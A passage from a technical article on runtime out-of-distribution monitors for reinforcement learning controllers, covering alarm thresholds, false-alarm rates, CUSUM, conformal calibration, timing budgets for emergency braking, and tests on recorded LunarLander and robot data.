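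Both rules apply one threshold to the whole episode, although clean scores often change during an episode. Suppose a lander's scores average 1 during the descent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 5 near the ground, with a standard deviation of 1. To avoid flagging ordinary landings, the threshold has to be about 7. A fault that raises the score to 4 during the descent stays below that threshold, even though 4 is six standard deviations above the descent average.

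A separate baseline for each time step, as in ACTI, solves this problem by comparing each score with the clean mean and standard deviation at that step. At the middle fault strength, Mittag and colleagues found that alarms came an average of 16.4 steps sooner with this method than with a single baseline for the whole episode. The AUROC hardly rose, so it does not reflect most of the benefit.

Using a separate baseline for each time step works only if episodes start from a similar point and unfold at a similar pace. If one lander touches down at step 180 and another at step 260, the baseline for step 200 mixes landed and flying craft. A cooling plant that runs for months has no episodes to align, so its engineers would have to use a baseline for each operating mode instead. The baselines are also rough, since a standard deviation estimated from 20 episodes is typically off by about 16%.

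### One score with two thresholds

PEDM, the prediction-error score from an ensemble of dynamics models, shows how much the threshold can matter. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold with the maximum rule when they tested it in OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026, and with a percentile when they tested it again in November.

| | OOD-RL-Bench | November study |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Highest score on held-out clean data | 95th percentile of separate clean scores |
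| Average AUROC | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Average detection delay | 271.9 steps out of a possible 334 | 12.5 steps |
| Environments and policies | One policy in LunarLander | Ten policies in each of six environments |
| Faults | Nine, at one strength each | Four, at five strengths each |

The threshold probably explains most of the gap, though differences in the environments and faults may explain some of it. All four faults in the November study were also among the nine in OOD-RL-Bench, where PEDM took at least 115 steps on average for every fault. Mittag and colleagues also attribute the slow alarms to the threshold, noting that many faulty scores were higher than the clean scores at the same time step but stayed below the maximum until late in the episode.

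For larger movements after a change in mass or engine power, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and raised an alarm after 297 steps. Simple window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised an alarm after 27 steps. Most detectors in OOD-RL-Bench set the alarm threshold at a high percentile. A team that picked the detector with the best AUROC would have been warned 270 steps later, largely because of this setting, which it could have changed quickly.

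Some of the fast alarms in the same benchmark are suspect, though, because a score that carries no information about a fault will still eventually cross a percentile threshold. When readings arrived late, the window statistics had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than guessing, yet raised an alarm after 73 steps on average. When only the main engine behaved differently, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.470, worse than guessing.

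### False alarms at 20 steps a second

At 20 steps a second, a clean alarm rate of 5% means one false alarm a second on average. If each one triggered the fallback, the vehicle from the braking example would hardly move.

The rate also affects how to read a detection delay. Suppose a detector is blind to a fault and raises alarms at random on a share $p$ of steps, independently of each other. The average number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm is

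$$\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{0.95}{0.05}=19.$$

In the November study, the average delay was 11.1 steps for ACTI and 12.5 for PEDM. By this standard, they were only 7 or 8 steps faster than chance.

In practice, however, false alarms cluster, because a gust or a difficult manoeuvre raises the score for many steps in a row. If false alarms come in runs of ten steps and still cover 5% of the time, the quiet stretches between them last 190 steps on average, and a blind detector would take about 180 steps to raise an alarm by luck. Ten of the fifteen detectors in the November study took longer than 19 steps, which is hard to explain unless their alarms cluster. ACTI's alarms almost certainly do, since each score is an average over 20 steps and shares 19 of them with the next score, so its 11-step delay is probably much shorter than luck would produce. Testers can measure the delay that luck would produce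 by picking arbitrary starting steps in clean episodes and counting the steps until the next alarm.

For many systems, even one false alarm a minute would be far too many. A requirement of one false alarm in ten hours allows one in

$$10\times 3{,}600\times 20=720{,}000$$

steps. Twenty calibration episodes of 1,000 steps contain 20,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes of operation. If none of them raises an alarm, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 6,700 steps, assuming independent steps. That would still allow a false alarm every five and a half minutes. To support the ten-hour figure with the same confidence, the team needs about 30 hours of clean operation without an alarm.

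Thirty hours of running time is easy to collect in a simulator and feasible on many real machines, but those hours also have to cover the conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. For example, thirty hours in calm weather give little information about the false alarm rate in wind.

### Smoothing and repeated high scores

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses weaker faults. The alternative is to wait for more evidence before raising an alarm, most simply by averaging the last few scores. Random variation partly cancels out in the average, while a lasting fault raises every score in it.

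Mittag and colleagues measured the effect of smoothing on ACTI at the middle fault strength. Without smoothing, the AUROC was 0.929 and the delay was 2.2 steps. A window of 20 steps raised the AUROC to 0.969 and the delay to 6.2 steps. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 2 m in the extra 4 steps, out of the 10 m available before it must brake, which may be acceptable for the gain in accuracy. They also report that a window of 5 steps keeps most of that gain with a shorter delay.

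How long smoothing delays an alarm depends on how severe the fault is. Suppose clean scores are 1, the threshold for the 20-step average is 2, and a fault raises each new score to 5. Each faulty score adds 0.2 to the average, so the fifth one triggers the alarm. If the fault raises the scores to 21, the first one triggers it. Smoothing therefore delays alarms mainly for moderate faults. A fault that raises the scores to only 1.5 never triggers an alarm at this threshold.

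Another option is to raise the alarm only after several high scores in a row. If 5% of clean steps score high and the steps are independent, five high scores in a row are very rare. The next table compares this case with one where 5% of clean steps still score high, but a high score is followed by another 80% of the time.

| High scores needed in a row | Shortest possible delay | Time between false alarms, independent steps | Time between false alarms, clustered steps |
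|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 steps | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 2 steps | 7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 4 steps | 47 hours | 12 seconds |

An engineer who calculated the false-alarm probability as 0.05⁵ would expect the monitor to run for almost two days without a false alarm, but it might last only 12 seconds. The only safe way to set the alarm rule is to test it on long, unbroken clean episodes and count the false alarms.

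Requiring an unbroken run can also miss intermittent faults. In the earlier example of the lander's stuck engine control, the transition score was high at steps 3 and 4, zero at step 5 and high again at step 6. A rule requiring three high scores in a row would start counting again at step 6, whereas a rule requiring three out of the last five would raise the alarm there.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

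The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It suits faults that raise the score only slightly but keep it raised. In the form that Mittag and colleagues give in OOD-RL-Bench, the running total is

$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-\nu-k).$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest score, $\nu$ is its clean average and $k$ is a slack that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The total $g_t$ never falls below zero, so low scores over a long quiet period can't offset high scores from a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when $g_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

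This example uses $\nu=1$, $k=0.5$ and $h=4$, so each step adds the score minus 1.5. The scores below include one harmless spike at step 3 and a weak fault that begins at step 6.

| Step | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 6 (fault begins) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
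| 10 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 11 | 2.3 | 4.6 (alarm) |

No threshold on single scores could detect this fault without also flagging the spike, because the spike is higher than every faulty score. CUSUM does not raise an alarm at the spike, but does raise one five steps after the fault begins. A severe fault with a score of 6 would trigger the alarm immediately.

Aljaafari and colleagues trace CUSUM back to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each new score, that test updates the ratio of how likely the scores so far would be under a fault to how likely they would be in normal operation. If the ratio rises above an upper limit, the test signals a fault. If it falls below a lower limit, the test stops with a result of normal operation.

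A runtime monitor can't use this test directly. The test needs the distribution of scores under the fault, which engineers usually don't have, and a fault may begin just after the test has ended with a finding of no fault. CUSUM avoids the second problem by returning its total to zero and continuing to monitor. The slack $k$ replaces the fault distribution with a simpler assumption about the smallest rise worth detecting. If a fault raises the average score by less than $k$, the total doesn't tend to keep growing.

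Engineers usually measure how often such rules raise false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of steps before the first alarm when nothing has changed. At 20 steps a second, one false alarm in ten hours corresponds to an average run length of 720,000 steps. If false alarms occur independently on 5% of steps, the average run length is 20 steps. For independent scores, CUSUM's average run length grows roughly exponentially with $h$, while its detection delay grows in proportion to $h$. Doubling $h$ therefore roughly doubles the delay but prevents far more than half of the false alarms.

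The results for reinforcement learning are less encouraging. According to Chobanov, Danesh and Fern used a cumulative sum of prediction errors in 2021. In the November study, adding CUSUM to DEXTER left the AUROC almost unchanged but increased the delay from 46.4 to 131.8 steps.

That comparison isn't quite fair to CUSUM, because the two versions had different threshold rules. For the CUSUM version, Mittag and colleagues based the threshold on the highest total in each clean episode. The clean alarm rates look similar, at 4.2% with CUSUM and 4.9% without, but a total that has climbed above the threshold tends to stay there. CUSUM's false alarms therefore probably came in a few long stretches and caused fewer separate interruptions than plain DEXTER's. A fair test would set both versions to the same average run length and compare their delays.

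CUSUM also accumulates any normal rise in the scores during an episode. If clean scores are always 0.6 higher than average near the ground, the total in the example above grows by 0.1 a step during every landing. Subtracting a baseline for each time step before summing would prevent this.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Percentile thresholds are only estimates, and they may be wrong when there is little data. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns them into guarantees that hold for any sample size. It ranks a new score among $n$ clean ones. Write $m$ for the number of clean scores at least as high as the new one. The conformal p-value is

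$$p=\frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 clean scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.01. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever $p$ is 0.05 or less has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm at a clean step, whatever the distribution of the scores. This guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it.

Prashant and colleagues use conformal prediction to provide a different guarantee. They run the policy for $M$ steps in the training environment and have each of $N$ networks reconstruct every next state. They sort the $MN$ errors from lowest to highest and use the one at position $\delta MN$ as the threshold. In deployment, a step counts as OOD if none of its $N$ errors is below the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that the detector catches a share $1-\delta$ of OOD steps.

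With one network and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors, so about 95% of clean steps count as OOD. If faults only increase the errors, the detector catches at least 95% of faulty steps, but raising an alarm on a random 95% of all steps would also catch about 95% of them. If a fault makes the errors smaller, as a frozen sensor might, the detector may catch fewer than 95%.

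Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate produces a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce false positives. An alarm then requires all five errors to reach the threshold, which brings the share of clean steps flagged to between 75% and 95%. It also makes alarms on faulty steps rarer, so the 95% detection rate is no longer guaranteed. Their AUROC results are unaffected because they don't use a threshold. An engineer can get a usable guarantee from this detector by setting the threshold near the top of the clean errors, which gives a limit on false alarms.

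Even that limit depends on exchangeability, which means the clean scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. Scores from separate, similar flights meet this condition reasonably well, but scores from successive steps of one flight don't, because a gust that raises the score at one step will probably still be blowing at the next.

Suppose one flight in ten is windy, and every step of a windy flight scores higher than any step of a calm one. A team calibrates on 20 flights of 1,000 steps each, one of which is windy. That flight supplies the top 5% of the scores, so a threshold at the 95th percentile lies between the calm and the windy scores. In service, the monitor flags every windy step, which is 10% of all steps and twice the intended rate. The chance that at most one of 20 flights is windy is 39%, whereas such an error would be practically impossible with 20,000 independent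 scores.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

Treating each episode as one observation largely removes the problem. The engineers take the highest score in each of $n$ clean episodes. If the episodes are exchangeable, the highest score in the next clean episode has a probability of at most $1/(n+1)$ of exceeding all of them. This bound holds however the steps within an episode depend on each other.

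With the maximum rule and 20 clean episodes of 50 seconds each, about one new clean episode in 21 may still raise a false alarm, or one every 17.5 minutes. To reduce this to one every ten hours, the team would need 719 clean episodes.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines calibration on whole episodes with a threshold that changes over time. Its method, FAIL-Detect, monitors robots trained to imitate human demonstrations, not robots trained by reinforcement learning. It aims to detect task failure rather than unfamiliarity itself, but like an OOD monitor, it calibrates without examples of failure.

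The researchers record successful runs and use them to calculate an average score $\mu_t$ and a margin $h_t$ for each time $t$. The robot raises an alarm when its score exceeds the threshold $\mu_t+h_t$. The researchers choose the margins so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, at most one successful run in 20 should cause a false alarm. A 5% false alarm rate per step, by contrast, would allow an average of 50 false alarms in a successful run of 1,000 steps.

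The guarantee holds only while conditions match those of the calibration runs. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera 10 cm mid-task, and thresholds from clean runs still worked well. On real robots, they started one task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula, and another with a green towel, although training had included only white and grey towels. Most scores then flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. The researchers suspect that even the successful runs were slower and jerkier than normal.

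These alarms are false for a failure detector but arguably correct for an OOD monitor, since the robots had never seen a green towel. Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by recalibrating on successful runs in the changed setting, which is possible only when a team knows about the change in advance.

### Betting against normal operation

Conformal test martingales are designed for continuous monitoring. They suit machines that run for months, for which a guarantee for each episode is of little use. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that conditions have changed. In normal operation, conformal p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to profit, and large winnings are evidence of a change.

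In the simplest version, the gambler bets on low p-values, and each step multiplies the money by $1.5-p$. A very unusual score with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.49, while an ordinary score with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches $c$ units, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/c$. With $c = 100$, that probability is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

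Such a strong guarantee makes the alarm slow. Since no bet can multiply the money by more than 1.5, reaching 100 units takes at least 12 steps, even if every score after the fault is higher than all the clean ones. The money may also have shrunk during a long normal period, in which case the gambler has to win back the loss first.

A variant called the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure avoids this by adding up the winnings of many gamblers, with a new one starting at each step. Its guarantee is weaker, an average run length of at least $c$ steps before a false alarm. Limiting false alarms to an average of one in ten hours would require a $c$ of 720,000. With the same bets and a fresh start, an alarm would then take at least 31 steps, but the braking vehicle has only 20. Bolder bets could reach the threshold sooner but would lose more whenever the scores look normal.

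Prinster and colleagues measured how long alarms took after they changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three tabular datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. With the average run length set to 20,000, alarms took between 102 and 156 observations. They did not test reinforcement learning, but at 20 steps a second these delays would be five to eight seconds, and false alarms could come as often as every 17 minutes on average.

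These guarantees also require the p-values to be independent of each other in normal operation, which is hard to satisfy with trajectories. The first four versions of the paper stated a theorem about this independence that was too general, and the fifth corrects it after a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem requires that each new observation doesn't depend on the order of the earlier ones. Raw states break this condition because a lander's next state depends on its current state. Prediction errors may come closer to meeting it, because a good dynamics model removes the predictable part of each movement. Engineers can check this by measuring whether successive errors on clean data are correlated.

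WATCH can also adapt to harmless changes. If the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same, it gives more weight to the calibration data that resembles the new inputs, which can prevent an unnecessary alarm. For an agent, the input would be the state and action, and the outcome would be the next state. This is risky for an OOD monitor. An agent that drifts into states it never met in training may act badly even though the physics is unchanged, and a monitor that had adapted to those states would not raise an alarm.

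Martingales are therefore a poor choice for triggering an emergency stop, but they could suit detecting gradual wear, where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter and the system may run for months. A team could trigger the fallback when a lightly smoothed score crosses a threshold, and use a martingale on the same prediction errors to decide when to call a technician.

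## Meeting the time limit

The vehicle in the braking example has one second, or 20 steps of 50 milliseconds (ms), before its brakes must take hold. The alarm rule can't use the whole second to collect evidence, because the sensors, detector and brakes also need some of it.

### Five parts of the delay

Between the start of a fault and an effective response, time passes in five ways:

- Sensing time, $T_s$, runs from a physical event until the readings reach the detector. A score that depends on an action's outcome must also wait one step for the next state.
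- Scoring time, $T_c$, is the time the detector needs to compute one score.
- Detection delay lasts $D$ steps of length $\Delta$, until the scores are high enough for an alarm.
- Hand-over time, $T_h$, runs from the alarm to the fallback's first command.
- Response time, $T_f$, runs from that command until it has its full effect.

If $N$ steps remain when the fault begins, the fallback works in time only if

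$$T_s+T_c+D\Delta+T_h+T_f\le N\Delta.$$

The sum should include the response time because the 20-step limit holds only if the brakes act at once. Real actuators lag, and so do some simulated ones. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, trained a braking agent in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car accelerates some time after the command. They added earlier distances, speeds and actions to the state so that a model could predict the next state. Without that history, a dynamics model could misclassify ordinary lag as a fault.

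Scoring time appears only once in the inequality because the detector can score one step while the next is under way. This works only if scoring a step takes less time than the step itself. Otherwise unscored steps pile up, and each score arrives with a longer delay than the last.

### Spending the 20 steps

The next table applies the inequality to ACTI, PEDM and DEXTER, three detectors from the November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues. Scoring times and detection delays come from the study, with each step lasting 50 ms. The other three rows are assumptions: 80 ms for sensing (one step plus 30 ms for the sensor), one step for the hand-over and 200 ms for the brakes to reach full force.

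| Part of the delay | ACTI | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing (assumed) | 80 ms | 80 ms | 80 ms |
| Scoring time | 0.0017 ms | 0.222 ms | 18 ms |
| Average detection delay | 555 ms (11.1 steps) | 625 ms (12.5 steps) | 2,320 ms (46.4 steps) |
| Hand-over (assumed) | 50 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Brake response (assumed) | 200 ms | 200 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 885 ms | 955 ms | 2,668 ms |
| Left from 1,000 ms | 115 ms | 45 ms | None |

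ACTI and PEDM meet the time limit, while DEXTER would raise its alarm more than a second after the vehicle had to brake. Detection delay is the largest part of the total in all three columns, at 63% for ACTI and 87% for DEXTER, while scoring time is below 1% for every detector. PEDM takes about 130 times as long as ACTI to compute a score, but this adds only 0.2 ms. Their detection delays differ by 1.4 steps, or 70 ms, and that difference was not statistically significant.

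Scoring time matters more for DEXTER when there are many readings. Its average scoring time ranged from 4 ms a step in LunarLander, with 8 readings, to 117 ms in Breakout, with 128. At 117 ms, it could not keep up with a 50 ms cycle. After one minute, it would have scored only the first 26 seconds, so its newest score would be 34 seconds out of date.

These delays are averages from six simulated environments, not measurements from the vehicle. The duration of a step also depends on how fast the controller runs. If a worn part takes half a second to noticeably affect the vehicle's movement, running the controller twice as fast doubles the delay in steps but leaves it unchanged in seconds. The detectors ran at clean alarm rates of about 5%, so a threshold strict enough for a real vehicle would lengthen the delays.

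The average delay also doesn't show how many alarms come in time. When a detector never raised an alarm, Mittag and colleagues counted the delay as lasting until the end of the episode. In a 1,000-step episode with a fault one-third of the way through, one miss in 100 runs adds about 6.7 steps to the average. ACTI's average of 11.1 steps could therefore result from mostly quick alarms and a few missed faults. An engineer needs to know the share of faults that trigger an alarm within the steps available, about 13 under the assumptions above.

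Two studies of braking agents come closer to the example. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a reinforcement learning controller in CARLA with 50 ms steps. The car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h, and heavy simulated rain misled the network that estimated the distance. Among the detector settings that raised no false alarms in 108 clean episodes, the fastest took an average of 13.3 steps to raise an alarm after the rain exceeded its training range. In that time, 0.66 seconds, a car at 90 km/h travels about 17 m. An alarm ended the simulation, so the study did not test whether the car could then have stopped.

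Gardille and Ahmad's method was much slower. It applies a statistical test to a series of prediction errors and needs more than 50 of them for a significant result. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this takes over five seconds, during which the example vehicle would travel more than 50 m. The test detected a 10% increase in the car's acceleration with an AUROC of 0.82, but it would be too slow for emergency braking even on a faster processor, because nearly all the delay comes from waiting for data.

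### Average speed and the slowest step

A control loop needs every score on time, so engineers must know how long the slowest step takes on the deployed hardware while the policy is running. Published scoring times rarely measure this. Mittag and colleagues report averages over complete stored trajectories, from 30 repetitions after five warm-up runs. These averages measure throughput, the number of steps a detector can process per second.

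A processor can score many stored transitions together, which can make the average time per transition much shorter than the time needed to score one alone. Suppose starting a calculation takes 0.2 ms and each transition adds 0.001 ms. A batch of 1,000 transitions then takes 1.2 ms, or 0.0012 ms each, but a single transition takes 0.201 ms. A live monitor can't wait for a batch, so it has to meet its time limit at the slower speed. *DARIS* (2025), on scheduling neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), likewise distinguishes servers, which group their inputs for efficiency, from real-time schedulers, which usually have to handle each input immediately.

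ACTI would still meet the time limit if one live score took 1,000 times as long as the published average, because that would be only 1.7 ms. The same factor would raise PEDM's time to 222 ms, more than four control steps, so a team should measure PEDM's speed one step at a time before relying on it.

Aljaafari and colleagues report that DEEDEE, the two-statistic detector, needs about 600 times less computation than DEXTER, but the times they list are for training, which took 2.17 seconds for DEEDEE and 20 minutes for DEXTER. Computing two statistics instead of 794 should also make each live score much faster. How much faster is unknown, partly because both methods still run a forest of decision trees for every reading.

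Cai and Koutsoukos reported the minimum, median and maximum execution times of two detectors on a desktop computer with a powerful GPU. The first detector compared the camera image with several reconstructions of it. With 10 reconstructions, it took between 37.3 and 38.1 ms. With 20, it took at least 75.1 ms, longer than the 50 ms step, although the paper describes the execution times as much smaller than the step. The second detector, which measures how far an image's compressed representation lies from the centre of the training data, took at most 2.4 ms.

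Run times vary more on small shared computers. Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, timed a small robot's lane-following program, which has no neural network. Running alone, it took 40.1 ms on average but 134.3 ms in the worst case. If the robot worked in 50 ms cycles, the program would usually finish within one cycle but could take up almost three.

If the policy and the monitor take turns on one processor, their slowest times must fit into the step together:

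$$C_{\text{policy}}+C_{\text{monitor}}\le\Delta.$$

*NAPER* (2025), which protects neural networks from memory errors, uses a similar condition, with the time left before the deadline on the right-hand side. It relies on the longest times observed in tests, but a later run could be slower. A team should therefore time individual steps over long runs, with the camera, policy and logging all active, and leave a margin above the slowest step.

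### Collisions after correct scores

Yuhas, Easwaran and colleagues tested how late detector scores affect Duckiebots, small wheeled robots that drive through a model town. In the first experiment, described in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021), a robot followed a lane towards an obstacle and had to stop when its camera images became OOD. The detector ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer, under an operating system without real-time scheduling.

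The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all 40, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold, so a test on recorded data that ignored scoring time would have counted every obstacle as detected. The five collisions happened because the scores arrived after the impact.

The median scoring time was about 0.54 seconds. Before the collisions, the last two scores had each taken between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds. Two slow scores in a row are especially harmful, because the detector always took the newest image and dropped those that arrived while it was busy. If an obstacle appears just after the detector has started on an image, the robot must wait for that score and then for the next one. The wait can reach

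$$T_{c,\text{current}}+T_{c,\text{next}},$$

or about 1.1 seconds at the median. In the slowest of the five cases, the last two scores together took 2.5 seconds.

Even in the successful runs, the robot often stopped close to the obstacle. The median distance left was 14.5 cm, and in 20 of the 35 runs the robot stopped within 20 cm. Yuhas and colleagues estimated from the recorded scores that with a lower threshold the robot would have stopped further away, but also more often when the obstacle was not yet a danger. They also suggest driving more slowly.

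The 2022 demonstration used a faster board, a Jetson Nano with 2 GB of memory, and a real-time version of Linux. The robot had to stop when confetti fell in front of it like snow. The detector averaged about 53 ms running alone. When it shared the board with lane following and an object-detection network, its response took up to 800 ms, though the robot still stopped before colliding or leaving the road. The object-detection network slowed down most. Yuhas and Easwaran suspect that the processor was almost fully occupied and that the programs had run out of memory, so the board kept moving data to and from slower storage. A real-time operating system can't fix a memory shortage by controlling which program runs first.

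### Designing the detector and the main network together

A monitor that shares a processor with the system it protects can make that system less safe. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, studied this problem with simulated street scenes and a real Jetson Nano. An object detector for cars and pedestrians and an OOD detector for heavy rain could each trigger the brakes. Both ran on the same GPU, one after the other, and had to finish within 250 ms.

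They measured risk as the probability of each failure multiplied by its severity. Failing to brake for a hazard had a severity of 3 and braking without one had a severity of 1:

$$R=3P(\text{missed hazard})+P(\text{needless braking}).$$

The next step was to search network sizes and thresholds for the design with the lowest risk that used no more processor time than the object detector alone. The best design reduced the object detector's images from 192 to 160 pixels a side and gave the OOD detector images of 64 pixels a side. Risk fell from 0.634 to 0.210, a drop of about two thirds. The paper's reported 42.3% reduction is the difference between the two risks in percentage points. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking.

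When Yuhas and Easwaran shortened the deadline to 200 ms, they found no workable design on that board. When they extended it to 333 ms, the lowest risk was 0.274, no better than at 250 ms, because the networks' accuracy had become the limit. The figures assume that successive images are independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A system that misses one rainy image will probably miss the next, so the calculation can't show how often a car would brake too late.

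### Making scores cheaper

When the input is a short list of readings, the simplest way to meet the time limit is to use a smaller model. In the November study, computing a single model's prediction error took 0.0006 ms a step, about 350 times faster than PEDM's group of five networks. The single model's average AUROC was only 0.006 lower, and its alarms came after 11.8 steps instead of 12.5. For detectors that use repeated samples, taking more of them can add nearly as much time as it saves. Without false alarms, Cai and Koutsoukos's image detector took 19.8 steps to raise an alarm with 5 reconstructions and 18.5 steps with 20. The extra reconstructions cut detection delay by about 69 ms but added 56 ms of scoring time, and the detector no longer kept up with the camera.

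Monitors that process camera images have more computation that can be cut. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) tried smaller image sizes and stored network weights with fewer bits, a technique called quantization. For one detector, response time fell by 37.5% and AUROC by 3.5%. For another, which uses motion between images, the reductions were 51.2% and 0.7%.

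A detector that uses less computation can stop detecting one kind of fault without the average loss showing it. With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, one version had an AUROC of 0.823 for changes in brightness, but its AUROC for rain was 0.5, no better than chance. A team that lowers the resolution should therefore repeat its tests for every fault in the specification. Quantization doesn't always save time. On the Jetson's GPU, computation with 16-bit numbers was often slower than with 32-bit ones, probably because the program spent time converting between them.

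Scoring only every few steps reduces the load without changing the detector. If the monitor scores every third step, a fault that begins just after a scored step may not be scored until two steps later, or 100 ms in the braking example. The delay is longer when the alarm rule needs several scores. Five high scores in a row take at least 4 steps when the monitor scores every step, but 12 to 14 when it scores every third. The engineers also have to recalibrate the alarm rule, since an average of 20 scores would cover 60 steps instead of 20.

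Another option is a fast check on every step, with a slower one only when the fast score is high. Cai and Koutsoukos timed suitable candidates, at about 2.2 and 37.4 ms, but did not combine them. If the fast check flagged 5% of clean steps, the average time would be

$$2.2+0.05\times37.4\approx4.1\text{ ms}.$$

During a fault, however, the slow check might run at every step, so the engineers must still reserve about 40 ms. When the slow check isn't running, the pair can save energy or free the processor for less urgent work. The pair also misses any fault that the fast check misses. The fast check can start a mild response, such as slowing down, while the slow check is still computing whether a stop is needed.

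Better scheduling helps when the hardware is fast enough on average but other programs compete for it. *UrgenGo* (2025) changes the priority and timing of GPU jobs according to their urgency, without needing the programs' source code. On a self-driving bus with 11 chains of tasks, it reduced the share of missed deadlines by 61%. A monitor for low-dimensional readings could avoid this competition by running on its own small processor. ACTI has about 15,000 parameters, which need only 60 kilobytes at four bytes each.

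### When the score arrives late

Yuhas and Easwaran's 2023 braking model discards any result that misses its deadline and takes no action in response. This avoids needless braking but treats a missing score like a safe one. The model also assumes that late OOD scores are equally likely in every kind of scene. That is reasonable in their design because the OOD detector always runs first. The assumption could fail if the OOD detector had to wait for the object detector, which takes longer when it finds more boxes in an image. A cluttered or badly distorted scene might then delay the monitor when the vehicle needed it.

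A safer rule is to treat a missing score as missing evidence, not as zero. A zero would pull down a running average and could prevent an alarm that was about to sound. Each score also needs the timestamp of the reading it came from. The monitor should still act on a late high score, since most faults listed in the specification persist. A late low score describes only the past, so it should not cancel a more recent warning.

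The time left in the budget limits how many scores in a row may go missing. In the table above, ACTI leaves 115 ms, enough for two missing steps of 50 ms. If a third score in a row is missing, the vehicle should either start the fallback or already be slowing down to gain time. PEDM leaves only 45 ms, so a single missing score exceeds the limit.

The monitor can't apply this rule if it has crashed, so a separate timer, called a watchdog, should start the fallback unless it receives a fresh score in time. Sha's sorting example has the same safeguard against late results.

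Late scores then become another source of false alarms. If 1% of scores were late, independently of each other, three in a row would occur about once every 14 hours at 20 steps a second. Late scores tend to cluster on a busy board, as the slow scores before the Duckiebot collisions did, so the real interval could be far shorter. The engineers should count the hand-overs caused by late scores during long clean runs on the deployed hardware and include them in the limit on false alarms.

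## Testing detectors on recorded data

Long tests on a real machine are expensive, and some faults would wreck it. Researchers therefore compare detectors mostly on stored trajectories, usually from a simulator. A typical test has six steps:

1. Record clean runs of the frozen policy and divide them into separate sets for fitting, calibration and testing.
2. Fit every detector to the same fitting set and choose its threshold on the calibration set.
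3. Inject a fault into test runs from a known step onwards, and label every later step as OOD.
4. Keep a clean twin of each faulty run, with the same random seed and so the same starting conditions.
5. Score both runs step by step, without using information from later steps.
6. Calculate AUROC from the scores, and the clean alarm rate and detection delay from the alarms.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the fifth step for detectors of task failure. The detectors scored every step of the stored runs instead of running while the robots worked, and the test recorded the first step with a warning.

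Every detector tested on a stored run receives the same input, because an alarm can't change the run. In a live test, one detector might stop the lander at step 170 and another at step 300. Their later inputs would then differ, and so might their results, even if both detectors were equally good. Stored runs can also be reused, so anyone with a new detector could test it on the same runs a year later and compare the results directly. A simulator also provides the exact step at which each fault began, which engineers rarely know after a real failure.

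### Nine faults in LunarLander

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026. It compares eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 faulty runs for each fault. The same trained LunarLander policy controls the lander in every run, and every fault begins at step 166 of 500.

Five of the faults use post-hoc injection, which alters the sensor readings in a finished recording. The other four use online injection, in which the simulator applies the fault while the policy is flying the craft. A stuck engine control requires online injection because editing the recorded actions would leave the craft on the path that the original actions produced.

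The table shows the best AUROC among the eight detectors for each fault, followed by the same detector's FPR at 95% TPR.

| Fault | What changes after step 166 | Injection | Best AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Random noise, scaled to each reading's normal variation | Post hoc | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Scrambled readings | Values of some readings change places in time | Post hoc | 0.999 | 0.000 |
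| Missing readings | Individual readings drop to zero at random | Post hoc | 0.998 | 0.000 |
| Sudden shift | All readings move to a new level and vary more | Post hoc | 0.997 | 0.006 |
| Larger movements | Every change of state grows by a fixed factor | Online | 0.927 | 0.170 |
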